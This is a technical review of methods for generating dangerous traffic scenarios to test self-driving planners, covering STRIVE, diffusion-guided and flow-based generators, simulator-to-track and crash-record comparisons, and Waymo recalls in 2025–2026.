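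The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, and the search uses two of its networks, the prior and the decoder. The prior takes the map and the last 2 seconds of movement. For each vehicle i, it outputs a normal distribution over a latent code z_i, a short list of numbers that represents what the vehicle will do next. The decoder turns the codes of all vehicles into 6 seconds of motion in half-second steps. It predicts accelerations and passes them through a bicycle model, so every code produces a path that obeys basic vehicle dynamics. Codes near the centre of the prior produce ordinary driving.

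STRIVE treats the planner under test as a black box, so it can't calculate how a small change in traffic would alter the planner's path. To get around this, it gives the ego vehicle a code of its own, z_plan, and adjusts that code until the traffic model's prediction Ŷ matches the path Y that the planner really took:

minimise ‖Ŷ − Y‖² − α log p(z_plan).

The second term, weighted by α, keeps the code reasonably likely. The prediction then stands in for the planner and provides gradients for the search. In the experiments, the prediction ended up within 1.23 m of the real path on average, for a car about 4 m long.

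At the same time, the search adjusts the codes of all the other vehicles to minimise a sum of four terms:

L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll.

**The collision term** pulls vehicles towards the ego vehicle:

L_adv = Σ_i Σ_t δ_t^i ‖y_t^i − ŷ_t‖²,

where y_t^i is the position of vehicle i at time t and ŷ_t is the predicted position of the ego vehicle. The weights δ_t^i are proportional to exp(−distance) and add up to 1. Suppose there are only two other vehicles and one moment to consider, with one vehicle 2 m away and the other 6 m away. Their weights are then 98% and 2%. The search therefore concentrates on whichever vehicle is closest to causing a crash, and the tester doesn't have to choose an attacker in advance.

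**The penalty for unlikely codes** is

L_prior = −(1/N) Σ_i γ_i log p(z_i), with γ_i = 1 − Σ_t δ_t^i.

In the example, γ is 2% for the attacker and 98% for the bystander, so the penalty almost disappears for the vehicle whose behaviour is most in doubt. Rempe and colleagues chose this deliberately because their training data contain no collisions, and they found it difficult to produce any with a large penalty on the attacker. The decoder still keeps the attacker's motion physically plausible, but the sum barely penalizes it for driving in a way that hardly any human would.

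**The penalty for leaving the original scene** is

L_init = (1/N) Σ_i γ_i ‖z_i − z_i,init‖²,

where z_i,init is the code that reproduces the recording. It has the same weights, so it too holds the bystanders in place and lets the attacker go. The last term, L_coll, penalises the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the drivable area.

Rempe and colleagues balanced the terms by inspecting a few generated scenes, so the result depends on their judgement. The result of the cut-in search similarly depended on the weight of its likelihood term.

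### Keeping only crashes with an escape

Several cars can box in the ego vehicle so that no planner could get out. STRIVE filters out such scenes with a second optimisation. It keeps the other vehicles on their dangerous paths and adjusts only the ego vehicle's code to avoid a collision, while keeping that code likely under the prior. If the optimisation finds no safe path, STRIVE discards the scene as unsolvable.

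A driver who knew in advance what everyone else would do could take a safe path found this way, but a planner that sees a swerve only once it has begun has less time. The filter therefore removes some hopeless cases but doesn't prove that a careful driver would have avoided the rest. AdvSim's rule has a similar gap. It keeps the human path clear, but a driver who sensibly brakes for the altered vehicle has already left that path.

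The experiments used nuScenes recordings with cars and trucks only. The researchers took 1,200 eight-second sequences and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to yield a useful collision. They attacked two planners. "Replay" repeats the recorded path whatever happens, and the rule-based planner reacts to traffic five times a second but can't change lanes.

| Planner | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, altered scenes | Share of those with an escape |
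|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0% | 43.7% | 82.4% |
| Rule-based | 1.2% | 27.4% | 86.8% |

For the rule-based planner, about 24% of the attempted scenes produced an avoidable crash. Each attempt took 6 to 7 minutes with ten vehicles.

Rempe and colleagues also built a baseline loosely based on AdvSim, which changes the acceleration profile of one chosen vehicle without a learned traffic model. They compared it with STRIVE on scenes where both methods caused a crash with the replay planner. STRIVE's attackers accelerated less (0.98 vs. 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% vs. 16.5%), and the crash was avoidable in more of its scenes (83.5% vs. 73.4%). The learned model therefore makes attacks more plausible, even with the penalty on the attacker almost switched off.

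The researchers also used the crashes to find specific repairs for the planner. Retuning the rule-based planner on a mix of ordinary and generated scenes cut its collision rate in new generated scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a second group of settings, which a small neural network switches on in dangerous moments, kept the rate in ordinary scenes at 4.6% and cut the rate in new generated scenes to 54.3%. In most of the head-on cases no settings helped, because the planner could not leave its lane. The researchers already knew of this limitation, so the experiment confirms that STRIVE can expose a known fault, but does not show that it finds unknown ones.

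### How guidance steers a diffusion model

Several later methods replace STRIVE's search with guided diffusion. At each noise-removal step, the diffusion network proposes a mean μ and a variance Σ for a slightly cleaner version of the traffic plan. Guidance moves that mean a little towards danger:

μ′ = μ + sΣ∇J(μ).

Here J is a danger score, ∇J is the direction in which it rises fastest, and s is the guidance strength. After each shift, the network keeps removing noise, which tends to pull the plan back towards familiar driving.

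The result approximates a draw from the original distribution multiplied by exp(sJ). For the invented cut-in, this new distribution can be calculated exactly. If J is minus the gap in metres, danger rises by one unit for every metre lost. Multiplying the gap's normal distribution by exp(sJ) then lowers its mean by 36s metres, because its variance is 36 m², and leaves its standard deviation at 6 m. The distribution of closing speed doesn't change.

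| Guidance strength s | Average gap | Cut-ins that end in a crash | Ordinary density at that gap, relative to 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m | 0.0014% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 21 m | 0.2% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 12 m | 7% | 1.1% |

At s = 0.75, the average gap would be 3 m, and 31% of the draws would have a negative gap, meaning the two cars overlap. More guidance produces more crashes and less ordinary traffic, and too much produces impossible scenes.

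In this example the tester could correct for the guidance by giving each crash a weight proportional to exp(−sJ), as in importance sampling. The weighted count would then give the true failure probability. This is much harder with a real traffic model because the shifts at each step only approximate the intended distribution, developers add further terms for realism, and some pick the most dangerous of several samples. The published crash rates therefore come without a correction that would convert them to rates for ordinary traffic.

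### Rewards, written requests and pursuit games

The danger score J can be obtained in several ways. *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to predict it as the total future reward of a traffic plan. This reward rises when another vehicle collides with the ego vehicle and falls when the other vehicles hit each other or leave the road. The diffusion model learns only from ordinary recordings, so attacking a different planner requires retraining only the small network. Xie and colleagues report more collisions for every new planner within 90 steps of practice. The method also runs more than ten times a second, so the other vehicles can respond to the ego vehicle during the simulation.

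AdvDiffuser modestly raised the crash rate of a simple rule-based planner, from 8.45% of scenes when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths to 11.03%. In the same test, the rate was 18.54% with AdvSim and 10.33% with STRIVE. AdvDiffuser's advantage was that fewer background vehicles collided with each other, 0.27% compared with 0.94% for AdvSim and 0.43% for STRIVE.

*LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester describe the danger in words. The request, such as a vehicle that overtakes and hits the ego vehicle, goes to the language model GPT-4o, which writes the danger score as program code. GPT-4o first rates the request as weak, medium or strong, with "gentle" counting as weak and "aggressive" as strong. It then picks weights between 0 and 1 for weak, 1 and 10 for medium, or 10 and 100 for strong, and fills in a template. If the code fails a test run, GPT-4o receives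 a second prompt to repair it. The diffusion model then produces ten candidates for each scene, and the method keeps the one that fits the request best.

Peng and colleagues compared LD-Scene with AdvSim, which they reimplemented, and with the published code for STRIVE. All three methods attacked a rule-based planner in nuScenes scenes:

| Measure | AdvSim | STRIVE | LD-Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker hits the ego vehicle | 24.72% | 22.69% | 40.75% |
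| Attacker leaves the road | 15.60% | 18.94% | 12.52% |
| Attacker hits a third vehicle | 0.56% | 0.90% | 4.93% |
| A third vehicle hits the ego vehicle | 0.91% | 1.08% | 2.17% |
| Time per scene | 338 s | 610 s | 229 s |

LD-Scene causes the most crashes, but its attackers hit third vehicles five to nine times as often as those of the other two methods. Guidance is not the cause, because with guidance switched off, the designated attacker still hit a third vehicle in 6.12% of scenes, while hitting the ego vehicle in only 1.26%. The underlying traffic model evidently produces many crashes without guidance, so some of the failures in the table may come from poor driving by the simulated vehicles.

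Phoolari and colleagues model dangerous scenarios as a game of pursuit. Their guidance alternates between updating the attackers' plans to raise the ego vehicle's cost and updating the ego vehicle's plan to lower it, so an attack has to work against a car that is trying to get away.

Both LD-Scene and the pursuit game have results for several guidance strengths:

| Method | Strength | Attacker hits the ego vehicle | Attacker leaves the road |
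|---|---|---|---|
| LD-Scene | Weak | 30.63% | 10.81% |
| LD-Scene | Medium | 40.75% | 12.52% |
| LD-Scene | Strong | 39.33% | 14.53% |
| Pursuit game | Lowest | 18.9% | 2.8% |
| Pursuit game | Middle | 33.6% | 3.9% |
| Pursuit game | Highest | 47.8% | 5.8% |

In the pursuit game, every increase brings more crashes and more off-road driving, and the average impact speed rises from 4.2 to 7.8 m/s. In LD-Scene, the step from medium to strong makes the scenarios less realistic by increasing off-road driving, without causing more crashes.

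Researchers who train an attacker by reinforcement learning face the same trade-off between danger and realism. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023) reward the attacker both for danger and for resembling human drivers, whom they modelled by adversarial imitation learning. They warn that methods that reward only danger often produce counter-intuitive crashes, such as two cars colliding rear to rear.

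### Learning from scenes that really became dangerous

Drivers rarely cause crashes on purpose, so Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use no attacker in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*. They searched real driving logs for dangerous moments, such as abrupt cut-ins and hard braking, and found about 500. Their model learns how these scenes differ from ordinary ones.

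Training has two stages. The first produces a variational autoencoder, much like STRIVE's, from ordinary and dangerous scenes together. The researchers then freeze it. In the second stage, every dangerous scene supplies two codes. Z₀ comes from the prior, which sees only the start of the scene, so it usually stands for an ordinary continuation. Z₁ comes from a network that also sees what happened next. A third network, v, learns the direction from one to the other:

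minimise E‖(Z₁ − Z₀) − v(Z_t, t)‖², where Z_t = (1 − t)Z₀ + tZ₁,

averaged over values of t between 0 and 1. To create a new dangerous scene, the method draws an ordinary code, follows v in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1, and decodes the result. Researchers call this flow matching.

The tester can stop the flow early to get a milder scene. Suppose the code held only the gap and closing speed of a cut-in, and the flow led from a 30 m gap closing at 3 m/s to a 12 m gap closing at 6 m/s. Halfway along a straight path, the gap would be 21 m and the closing speed 4.5 m/s. The ego vehicle would then stop closing in with about 17 m to spare, compared with 6 m at the end of the flow.

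500 scenes is a small training set for a neural network, so Gong and colleagues added about 10,000 simulated ones in which a rule-driven car cuts in or brakes hard. They tested the model on a held-out fifth of the real dangerous scenes. A near miss here means the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 3 seconds.

| Method | Near misses | Vehicles that collide |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, trained on all scenes | 22.9% | 0.7% |
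| Autoencoder, trained on dangerous scenes only | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% |
| Flow model | 45.8% | 1.6% |

None of the real scenes ended in a collision, so STRIVE's 7.0% collision rate is a sign of unrealistic traffic by this standard. The flow model comes much closer to the researchers' goal of creating dangerous traffic without collisions.

With only about 100 test scenes, each near-miss rate has a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points, and the lead over STRIVE is a little more than two standard errors. The rates are also hard to reconcile with the reported times to collision. For all but one of the methods in the table, the median lowest time to collision is below 3 seconds, which would make at least half of the scenes near misses. It is therefore safer to use the percentages to rank the methods than to treat them as absolute rates.

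The near-miss rate was 58.3% when 40% or 60% of the scenes used to train the flow were real and the rest simulated, compared with 39.5% for simulated scenes alone and 35.4% for real scenes alone.

In these results the traffic model also drives the ego vehicle, so a near miss does not show that any particular driving system has a weakness. The tester still has to run the system in the generated scene. It is also unknown how often the generated scenes would occur in real traffic. The model learns what dangerous scenes look like from a set that the researchers selected, repeated and supplemented with scripted cut-ins, so a manoeuvre may be common in its output because it was common in the script. To estimate a failure rate, the tester would need to know how many miles of driving produced the 500 real scenes and reproduce those scenes in their true proportions.

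### Photorealistic video

Many newer driving systems plan a path directly from camera images, so a list of vehicle positions is not enough to test them. *Challenger*, a 2026 conference paper by Xu, Li and colleagues, generates a dangerous manoeuvre and then a video of it.

Challenger picks a random background vehicle and draws a batch of possible paths for it from a diffusion model of human driving. A simulated controller tries to follow each path with a vehicle of the right size, which shows what the vehicle could physically do. The results score higher for coming close to the ego vehicle and lower for leaving the road or hitting anything. Challenger draws the next batch from these results, favouring those with high scores, then adds some noise to the paths and uses the diffusion model to clean them up. After several rounds, it keeps the highest-scoring path. It discards the whole scene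 unless the chosen vehicle avoids every collision and the ego vehicle could still follow its recorded path safely.

A second diffusion model then renders the scene as video from six cameras around the ego vehicle. Rendering takes a lot of computation, so it happens only once, after the search has finished.

Xu and colleagues tested four published driving networks, UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. They report significantly more collisions in the generated scenes, and failures that often transferred from one network to another. Transfer may be stronger than with AdvSim because Challenger never runs a driving system while it searches for a path, so it can't tailor the scene to a particular system.

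Generated video can also cause failures by itself. If the renderer draws a car with blurred edges, the network may miss it for a reason that would never arise with a real camera. To separate these failures from those caused by the altered traffic, a tester can render the unaltered scene with the same model and count only the collisions that the altered scene adds. Xu and colleagues describe their method as a complement to real-world testing rather than a substitute for it.

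### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

A crash rate of 40.75% for LD-Scene is a measure of how often the generator got the crash it was looking for. It depends on the planner, on which recordings the researchers kept, and on how long they let the search run. STRIVE's results vary widely for these reasons, although all three tests below used nuScenes and a rule-based planner:

| Who ran the test | AdvSim | STRIVE | Own new method |
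|---|---|---|---|
| Rempe and colleagues | not tested | 27.4% | STRIVE |
| Xie and colleagues | 18.54% | 10.33% | 11.03% |
| Peng and colleagues | 24.72% | 22.69% | 40.75% |

LD-Scene's 40.75% and AdvDiffuser's 11.03% therefore can't be compared directly. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no universally accepted benchmark for dangerous scenarios. Peng and colleagues in 2025 and Gong and colleagues in 2026 each ran several generators on the same scenes, but each team had developed the method that won its comparison, and Gong and colleagues used their own company's data. Phoolari and colleagues leave the Waymo challenge's official measures for future work.

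Realism is even harder to compare, because nearly every team measures it differently. Peng and colleagues count collisions and off-road driving among the other vehicles. Gong and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, compare histograms of speed and acceleration with those from recordings. Phoolari and colleagues do this for acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and report the distance from the recordings, so lower scores are better. Their unguided traffic scores 0.46, their strongest attack 0.66, and ordinary lane-following traffic driven by the Intelligent Driver Model 0.80. Taken at face value, these scores mean that an attack that deliberately chases the ego vehicle and hits it in almost half of all scenes is more realistic than the ordinary traffic, but the scene sets differ in size.

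Averaging explains part of this. Phoolari and colleagues simulate up to 64 vehicles for 8 seconds and pool the data from all of them in one histogram. With 64 vehicles, a violent 1-second swerve makes up 0.2% of the data, even if it alone causes the crash. Scoring only the attacker over the seconds before impact would be more informative.

### Penalties are not probabilities

STRIVE's penalty for unlikely codes uses the logarithm of a density, which is not a reliable measure of how often drivers behave that way. The average negative log-likelihood of the attacker's code was 323.4 for STRIVE and 962.9 for the bicycle-model baseline. Taken literally, a typical STRIVE attack would be about 10²⁷⁸ times as likely as a typical baseline attack, which no amount of traffic could confirm. The difference shows little more than that the baseline's attacks are further from anything in the training data.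 The measure also favors STRIVE because it comes from the same traffic model that shaped STRIVE's attacks.

The nuScenes data contain no crashes, so the density that the network assigns to a fatal swerve is an extrapolation, and we can't check it against those recordings either.

Xie and colleagues also question how much simulating highly improbable dangers contributes to safety. They suggest that it may be more useful to assess how likely a simulated scene is to occur on real roads.

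### Easy targets

The planners in these tests are often much simpler than the software in a commercial vehicle. A replayed ego vehicle can't react to anything, and a planner that can't change lanes can't avoid a car that comes straight at it. This is probably why head-on crashes were the most common type that STRIVE found. AdvDiffuser and LD-Scene also report their main results against simple rule-based planners.

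The truck tests by Warner and colleagues showed that such a planner can crash much more easily than a commercial one. AdvSim and Challenger attack more capable neural networks, but in open loop, so those networks cannot detect the danger a moment later and brake.

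## Comparing simulated failures with test tracks, crash records and robotaxi recalls

A simulated crash is evidence about a real car only if the real car would also crash, or nearly crash, in the same situation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can produce false alarms, which are failures that don't happen in reality and waste engineers' time. It can also create false confidence by letting the system pass tests it would fail on the road.

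One review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Making simulated camera images more realistic, for example, doesn't show that the car would pass and fail the same tests on a real road as in simulation.

### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a real car, a Lincoln sedan running version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo software. In each test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. Test cases vary in the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the stop (4 to 7 m) and the length of the stop (1 to 3 seconds). A run is unsafe if the centre of the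 car comes within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian.

The team drew 1,294 cases from uniform distributions and ran them in a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. About 2% were unsafe. They used a plot of the results to choose two unsafe cases, three marginal ones that passed but lay close to failures, and two with only safe cases around them. They left out a second group of failures, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

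On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so a person started it when a countdown ended. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

| Test case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
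| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. If simulation results were unrelated to track results, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, although that calculation treats repeated runs of the same case as independent. The sample is also small. With only eight runs, the true share of unsafe runs among cases that failed in simulation could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

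Even with a 93% success rate on the track for cases that passed in simulation, simulation could miss many failures, because nearly all cases pass. If 62.5% of the roughly 26 unsafe cases failed on the track, there would be about 16 failures. If only 1% of the other 1,268 cases failed there, that would add about 13 more. There were far too few track runs to show whether the miss rate for clearly safe cases is 1% or 10%.

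A matching verdict also doesn't mean the car failed for the same reason. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers attribute another unsafe run of the same test case to the planner. The planner was the likely cause of four of the six unsafe runs. In those four, Apollo typically switched between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.

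Fremont and colleagues then measured what the dummy actually did in four of the track runs and simulated each run five more times with those measurements. At the worst moment, the car's simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 on a scale that counts a metre or a second as one unit. The repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4. The researchers conclude that their simulator was good enough to select track tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

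Other researchers have used model cars, which are much cheaper to crash. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove one with a camera and a depth sensor around small indoor tracks. They compared four set-ups:

- a full simulation;
- a real car that receives simulated sensor data;
- a real car whose real sensor data include virtual obstacles;
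- a fully real test.

Differences in what the sensors registered changed the driving more than differences in how the car moved. The mix of real images and virtual obstacles reproduced the real failures best. That is encouraging for developers who want to test dangerous situations without a real obstacle, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution in their review that results from a scaled-down vehicle don't by themselves show that the same holds for a full-size one.

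### When two simulators give different verdicts

Running the same test in a second simulator costs far less than renting a track. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a car, steered by a lane-keeping network on a 70 m road with three curves, that stays in its lane in one simulator but leaves it in two others. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others. When the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads that caused trouble in both, the share rose to 70%.

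Failures that appear in both simulators are labelled "valid", but the simulators can have the same flaw. For instance, if neither models worn lane markings, neither will show how the network responds to them.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that earlier work found low agreement between two commercial simulators in tests of a pedestrian detector. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one, using two driving systems that researchers also operate on real vehicles. The simulators' verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

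Most of those matches were scenarios that the system passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of all scenarios were failures in both. Between 6.5% and 25% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, depending on the system and on which simulator's failures are used as the starting point. Overall, the simulators agreed no more often than chance would predict. The error rates in the paper imply that two simulators with the same failure rates but unrelated results would match in about 78% and 67% of cases.

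Sorokin and colleagues use the fast simulator only where a trained classifier predicts that its result will agree with the detailed simulator's. Their search found 2.1 times as many failures as one that used only the detailed simulator, and they confirmed all of these failures in the detailed simulator. But when they checked a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for the emergency-braking test and 16% for the FrenetiX test. A tester who accepts passes from the fast simulator will therefore miss many failures, and the detailed simulator may also miss failures that occur on the road.

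The same scenario can pass on one run and fail on another, even in the same simulator. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, so they attribute the variation between repeated runs to the Apollo driving software or to its connection with the simulator. Small timing differences in the driving software can change what the car does, and the tester cannot set them as part of the scenario X. If a scenario causes a crash in half of all runs, a tester who runs it once has an even chance of recording it as safe.

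### Synthetic crashes beside recorded ones

Simulated failures can also be compared with crash records, which doesn't require repeating a test. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compares 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 reports that companies testing self-driving cars filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It includes only reports of crashes in which the car was driving itself. The simulated collisions come from DeepScenario, a public collection, and were found by a search that made Apollo crash on a virtual map of San Francisco.

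| Share of collisions | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Vehicle hits pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Unusual road condition, such as construction | 3.2% | 0% |

About half of the simulated crashes happen in rain because DeepScenario gave rain and sunshine equal shares. A tester could correct this with importance weights that count each rainy crash less, but weights cannot correct the zero in the last row because the search never produced such a crash. DeepScenario's lead developer told the researchers that the simulator could not represent construction sites or holes in the road.

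Song and colleagues also looked for a real counterpart to each kind of simulated crash. They found an exact match for 17 of the 24 kinds and conclude that the simulated and real sets are similar. But the descriptions cover only weather, light, road surface, road condition and crash type, so two matching crashes can still differ in speed, location and cause. The 24 kinds are also every combination DeepScenario could have produced, since it had two kinds of weather, two of light and six crash types.

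The California reports don't include how many miles the companies drove in rain or at night, so the 5% share is weak evidence of whether rain is dangerous for these cars.

Simulated and real crashes also differ in the seconds before impact. In real crashes, vehicles brake harder as the collision approaches, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors for Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). In crashes generated by STRIVE and LD-Scene, two of the methods from the previous section, the attacking vehicle mostly keeps accelerating. A vehicle that accelerates at 1 m/s² for the last second arrives 6 m/s faster than if it had braked at 5 m/s². These generated crashes may therefore be more severe and harder to avoid than real ones. The paper also introduces its own generator, CrashSim, and reports that it matches real crashes more closely in this respect.

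### Rebuilding real crashes

Testers can also start from crash records. They use police reports, damage and any video to estimate how the vehicles moved before impact, then replace one of the drivers with the system under test and run the scene again. Song and colleagues list earlier projects that extracted such scenarios from the text of police reports, accident sketches and videos. *PCASim* (2026) cites Waymo's study of how its system behaved in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from an area where its cars operate.

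The result depends on which driver the tester replaces with the system. If a human ran a red light, putting the system in that driver's place mainly shows that it stops at red lights, while putting it in the other car tests whether it can avoid a driver who runs one.

A reconstruction is plausible because something like it has happened, but the evidence rarely determines every detail. Suppose the driver in the invented cut-in example reacted after 0.5 seconds, braked at 6 m/s² and hit the other car at a relative speed of 4 m/s. A cut-in at 8 m with a closing speed of 8 m/s would produce this impact, and so would one at 12 m with 10 m/s. A system with the same reaction time that brakes at 7.5 m/s² crashes in the first case but not in the second. The tester should run the whole range of scenarios that fit the evidence.

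The share of reconstructed crashes that a system avoids does not measure its crash rate, because the set includes only scenes in which human drivers failed. The set leaves out situations that people handle without trouble but in which the system might cause a crash.

Waymo has another source of scenarios in the moments when a test driver takes over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company works out what would have happened otherwise:

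1. It starts a simulation with the car's position and speed just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data.
2. It lets the driving software continue and computes where the car would have gone.
3. It checks whether that path overlaps the recorded position of any other road user.
4. Where necessary, it also simulates how the others would have reacted. The car behind, for example, would not have followed its recorded path if the Waymo in front had braked.

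The result of the last step depends on a model of human behaviour, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls such modelling an active area of research. Waymo also says in the paper that neither simulation nor driving is enough on its own to judge whether a system is ready.

The simulated collisions after takeovers can also reveal gaps in a test set. Waymo tested collision avoidance in more than 13,000 scenarios for its operations in San Francisco and Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports that the company reviewed simulated post-takeover collisions to confirm that the scenarios covered what its test drivers had met on the road. However, a check for overlapping positions would not detect a car driving into deep water with nobody else around.

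### Five problems that led to recalls

Researchers can start from a known road failure in one of Waymo's recalls and work out what a simulator would need to reproduce it. Waymo usually fixes such problems with a software update, so a recall doesn't necessarily take the cars off the road.

| Problem | Recall | Vehicles | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | nearly 3,000 in a later federal query | at least 19 in Austin |
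| Entering flooded roads | May 2026 | about 3,800 | one in San Antonio prompted the recall |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | at least 13 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 |
| Mishandling police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | one collision |

For each problem, we can ask whether a search over the positions and speeds of road users could have represented it. The answer applies only to that type of search and doesn't show what Waymo simulated before the incidents, since the company may have tested these situations and still missed the failure.

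A search over positions and speeds can place a stopped school bus on the road, but it also needs a variable for the flashing red lights and a different definition of failure. Measured by time to collision, driving past a school bus is no worse than driving past any other parked bus, so a tester would need a formal rule that the ego vehicle must not pass while the lights flash. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that one Waymo drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

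Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but the Austin school district then listed at least five more violations. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That period may include far more driving than the one before, so we can't tell from the counts whether the violation rate fell, only that the update did not eliminate the problem.

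On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports that the road had a 40 mph limit and that the car slowed down before entering the water. A simulated scenario needs a variable for water depth to reproduce this failure, because rearranging other vehicles would not cause it. A test of the whole system also needs a realistic simulation of how water appears in camera and lidar data. Waymo responded by updating its maps with more weather-related restrictions on where the car may drive, so a flooded road that was inside the operational design domain before the recall may now be outside it.

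Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways. A simulator can represent the cones and barriers as objects, but a search for collisions will count the run as safe if the car drives between them without touching anything. To catch this error, the tester has to mark the ramp as closed, show the signs to the driving system and count entry as a failure.

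**Closed freeway lanes.** Eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. One Waymo tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that the manoeuvre also confused him when he first encountered it, but the lights made him stay behind.

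Positions and speeds can represent the police cars' movements exactly, but not their lights or authority. Without those, the cars look like slow, erratic drivers, and a planner might reasonably try to pass them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". After the state barred its cars from freeways, Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

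On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A search over positions and speeds could find this collision if the model includes hidden vehicles, but the tester might mistake it for an unavoidable crash with a car that nobody could see. To expose the actual fault, the scenario has to include the officer's gesture and the officer's disappearance from view, and the rule has to treat the order as still in force. Waymo completed the software update for this problem on 6 November.

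An incident in Santa Monica in January 2026 fits an ordinary scenario search much better. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. The important variables are the child's starting point, speed and timing, as in the pedestrian tests of Koren and colleagues, plus a parked vehicle that blocks the view. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed, but that claim depends on a model of the human driver. Federal agencies were still investigating the collision in November.

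### What fleet crash rates can check

The recalls are consistent with the low crash rates in the first section, which come from Waymo and from an outside comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. According to Waymo, none of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't appear in these statistics.

Closed-lane incidents are also rare. The fleet would have driven more than 20 million miles between 1 October and 6 November at its March 2026 pace of a little over 4 million miles a week. There were eight closed-lane incidents in that time, which would be fewer than one per 2.5 million miles. The rate per freeway mile is higher, because the cars spend much of their time on other roads. Even with a perfect model of closed lanes, a tester who drew simulated drives at random would need millions of miles to see one such incident.

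Evaluators can check a simulated failure rate directly against fleet data if the crashes are common enough. Suppose a simulation predicts one minor crash per million miles. At the fleet's 4 million miles a week, evaluators should see about 40 in ten weeks, give or take six. A count of 60 would be strong evidence that the simulation underestimates the crash rate. If the simulation predicts one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the expected count reaches one only after 25 weeks, and the software will probably have changed by then.

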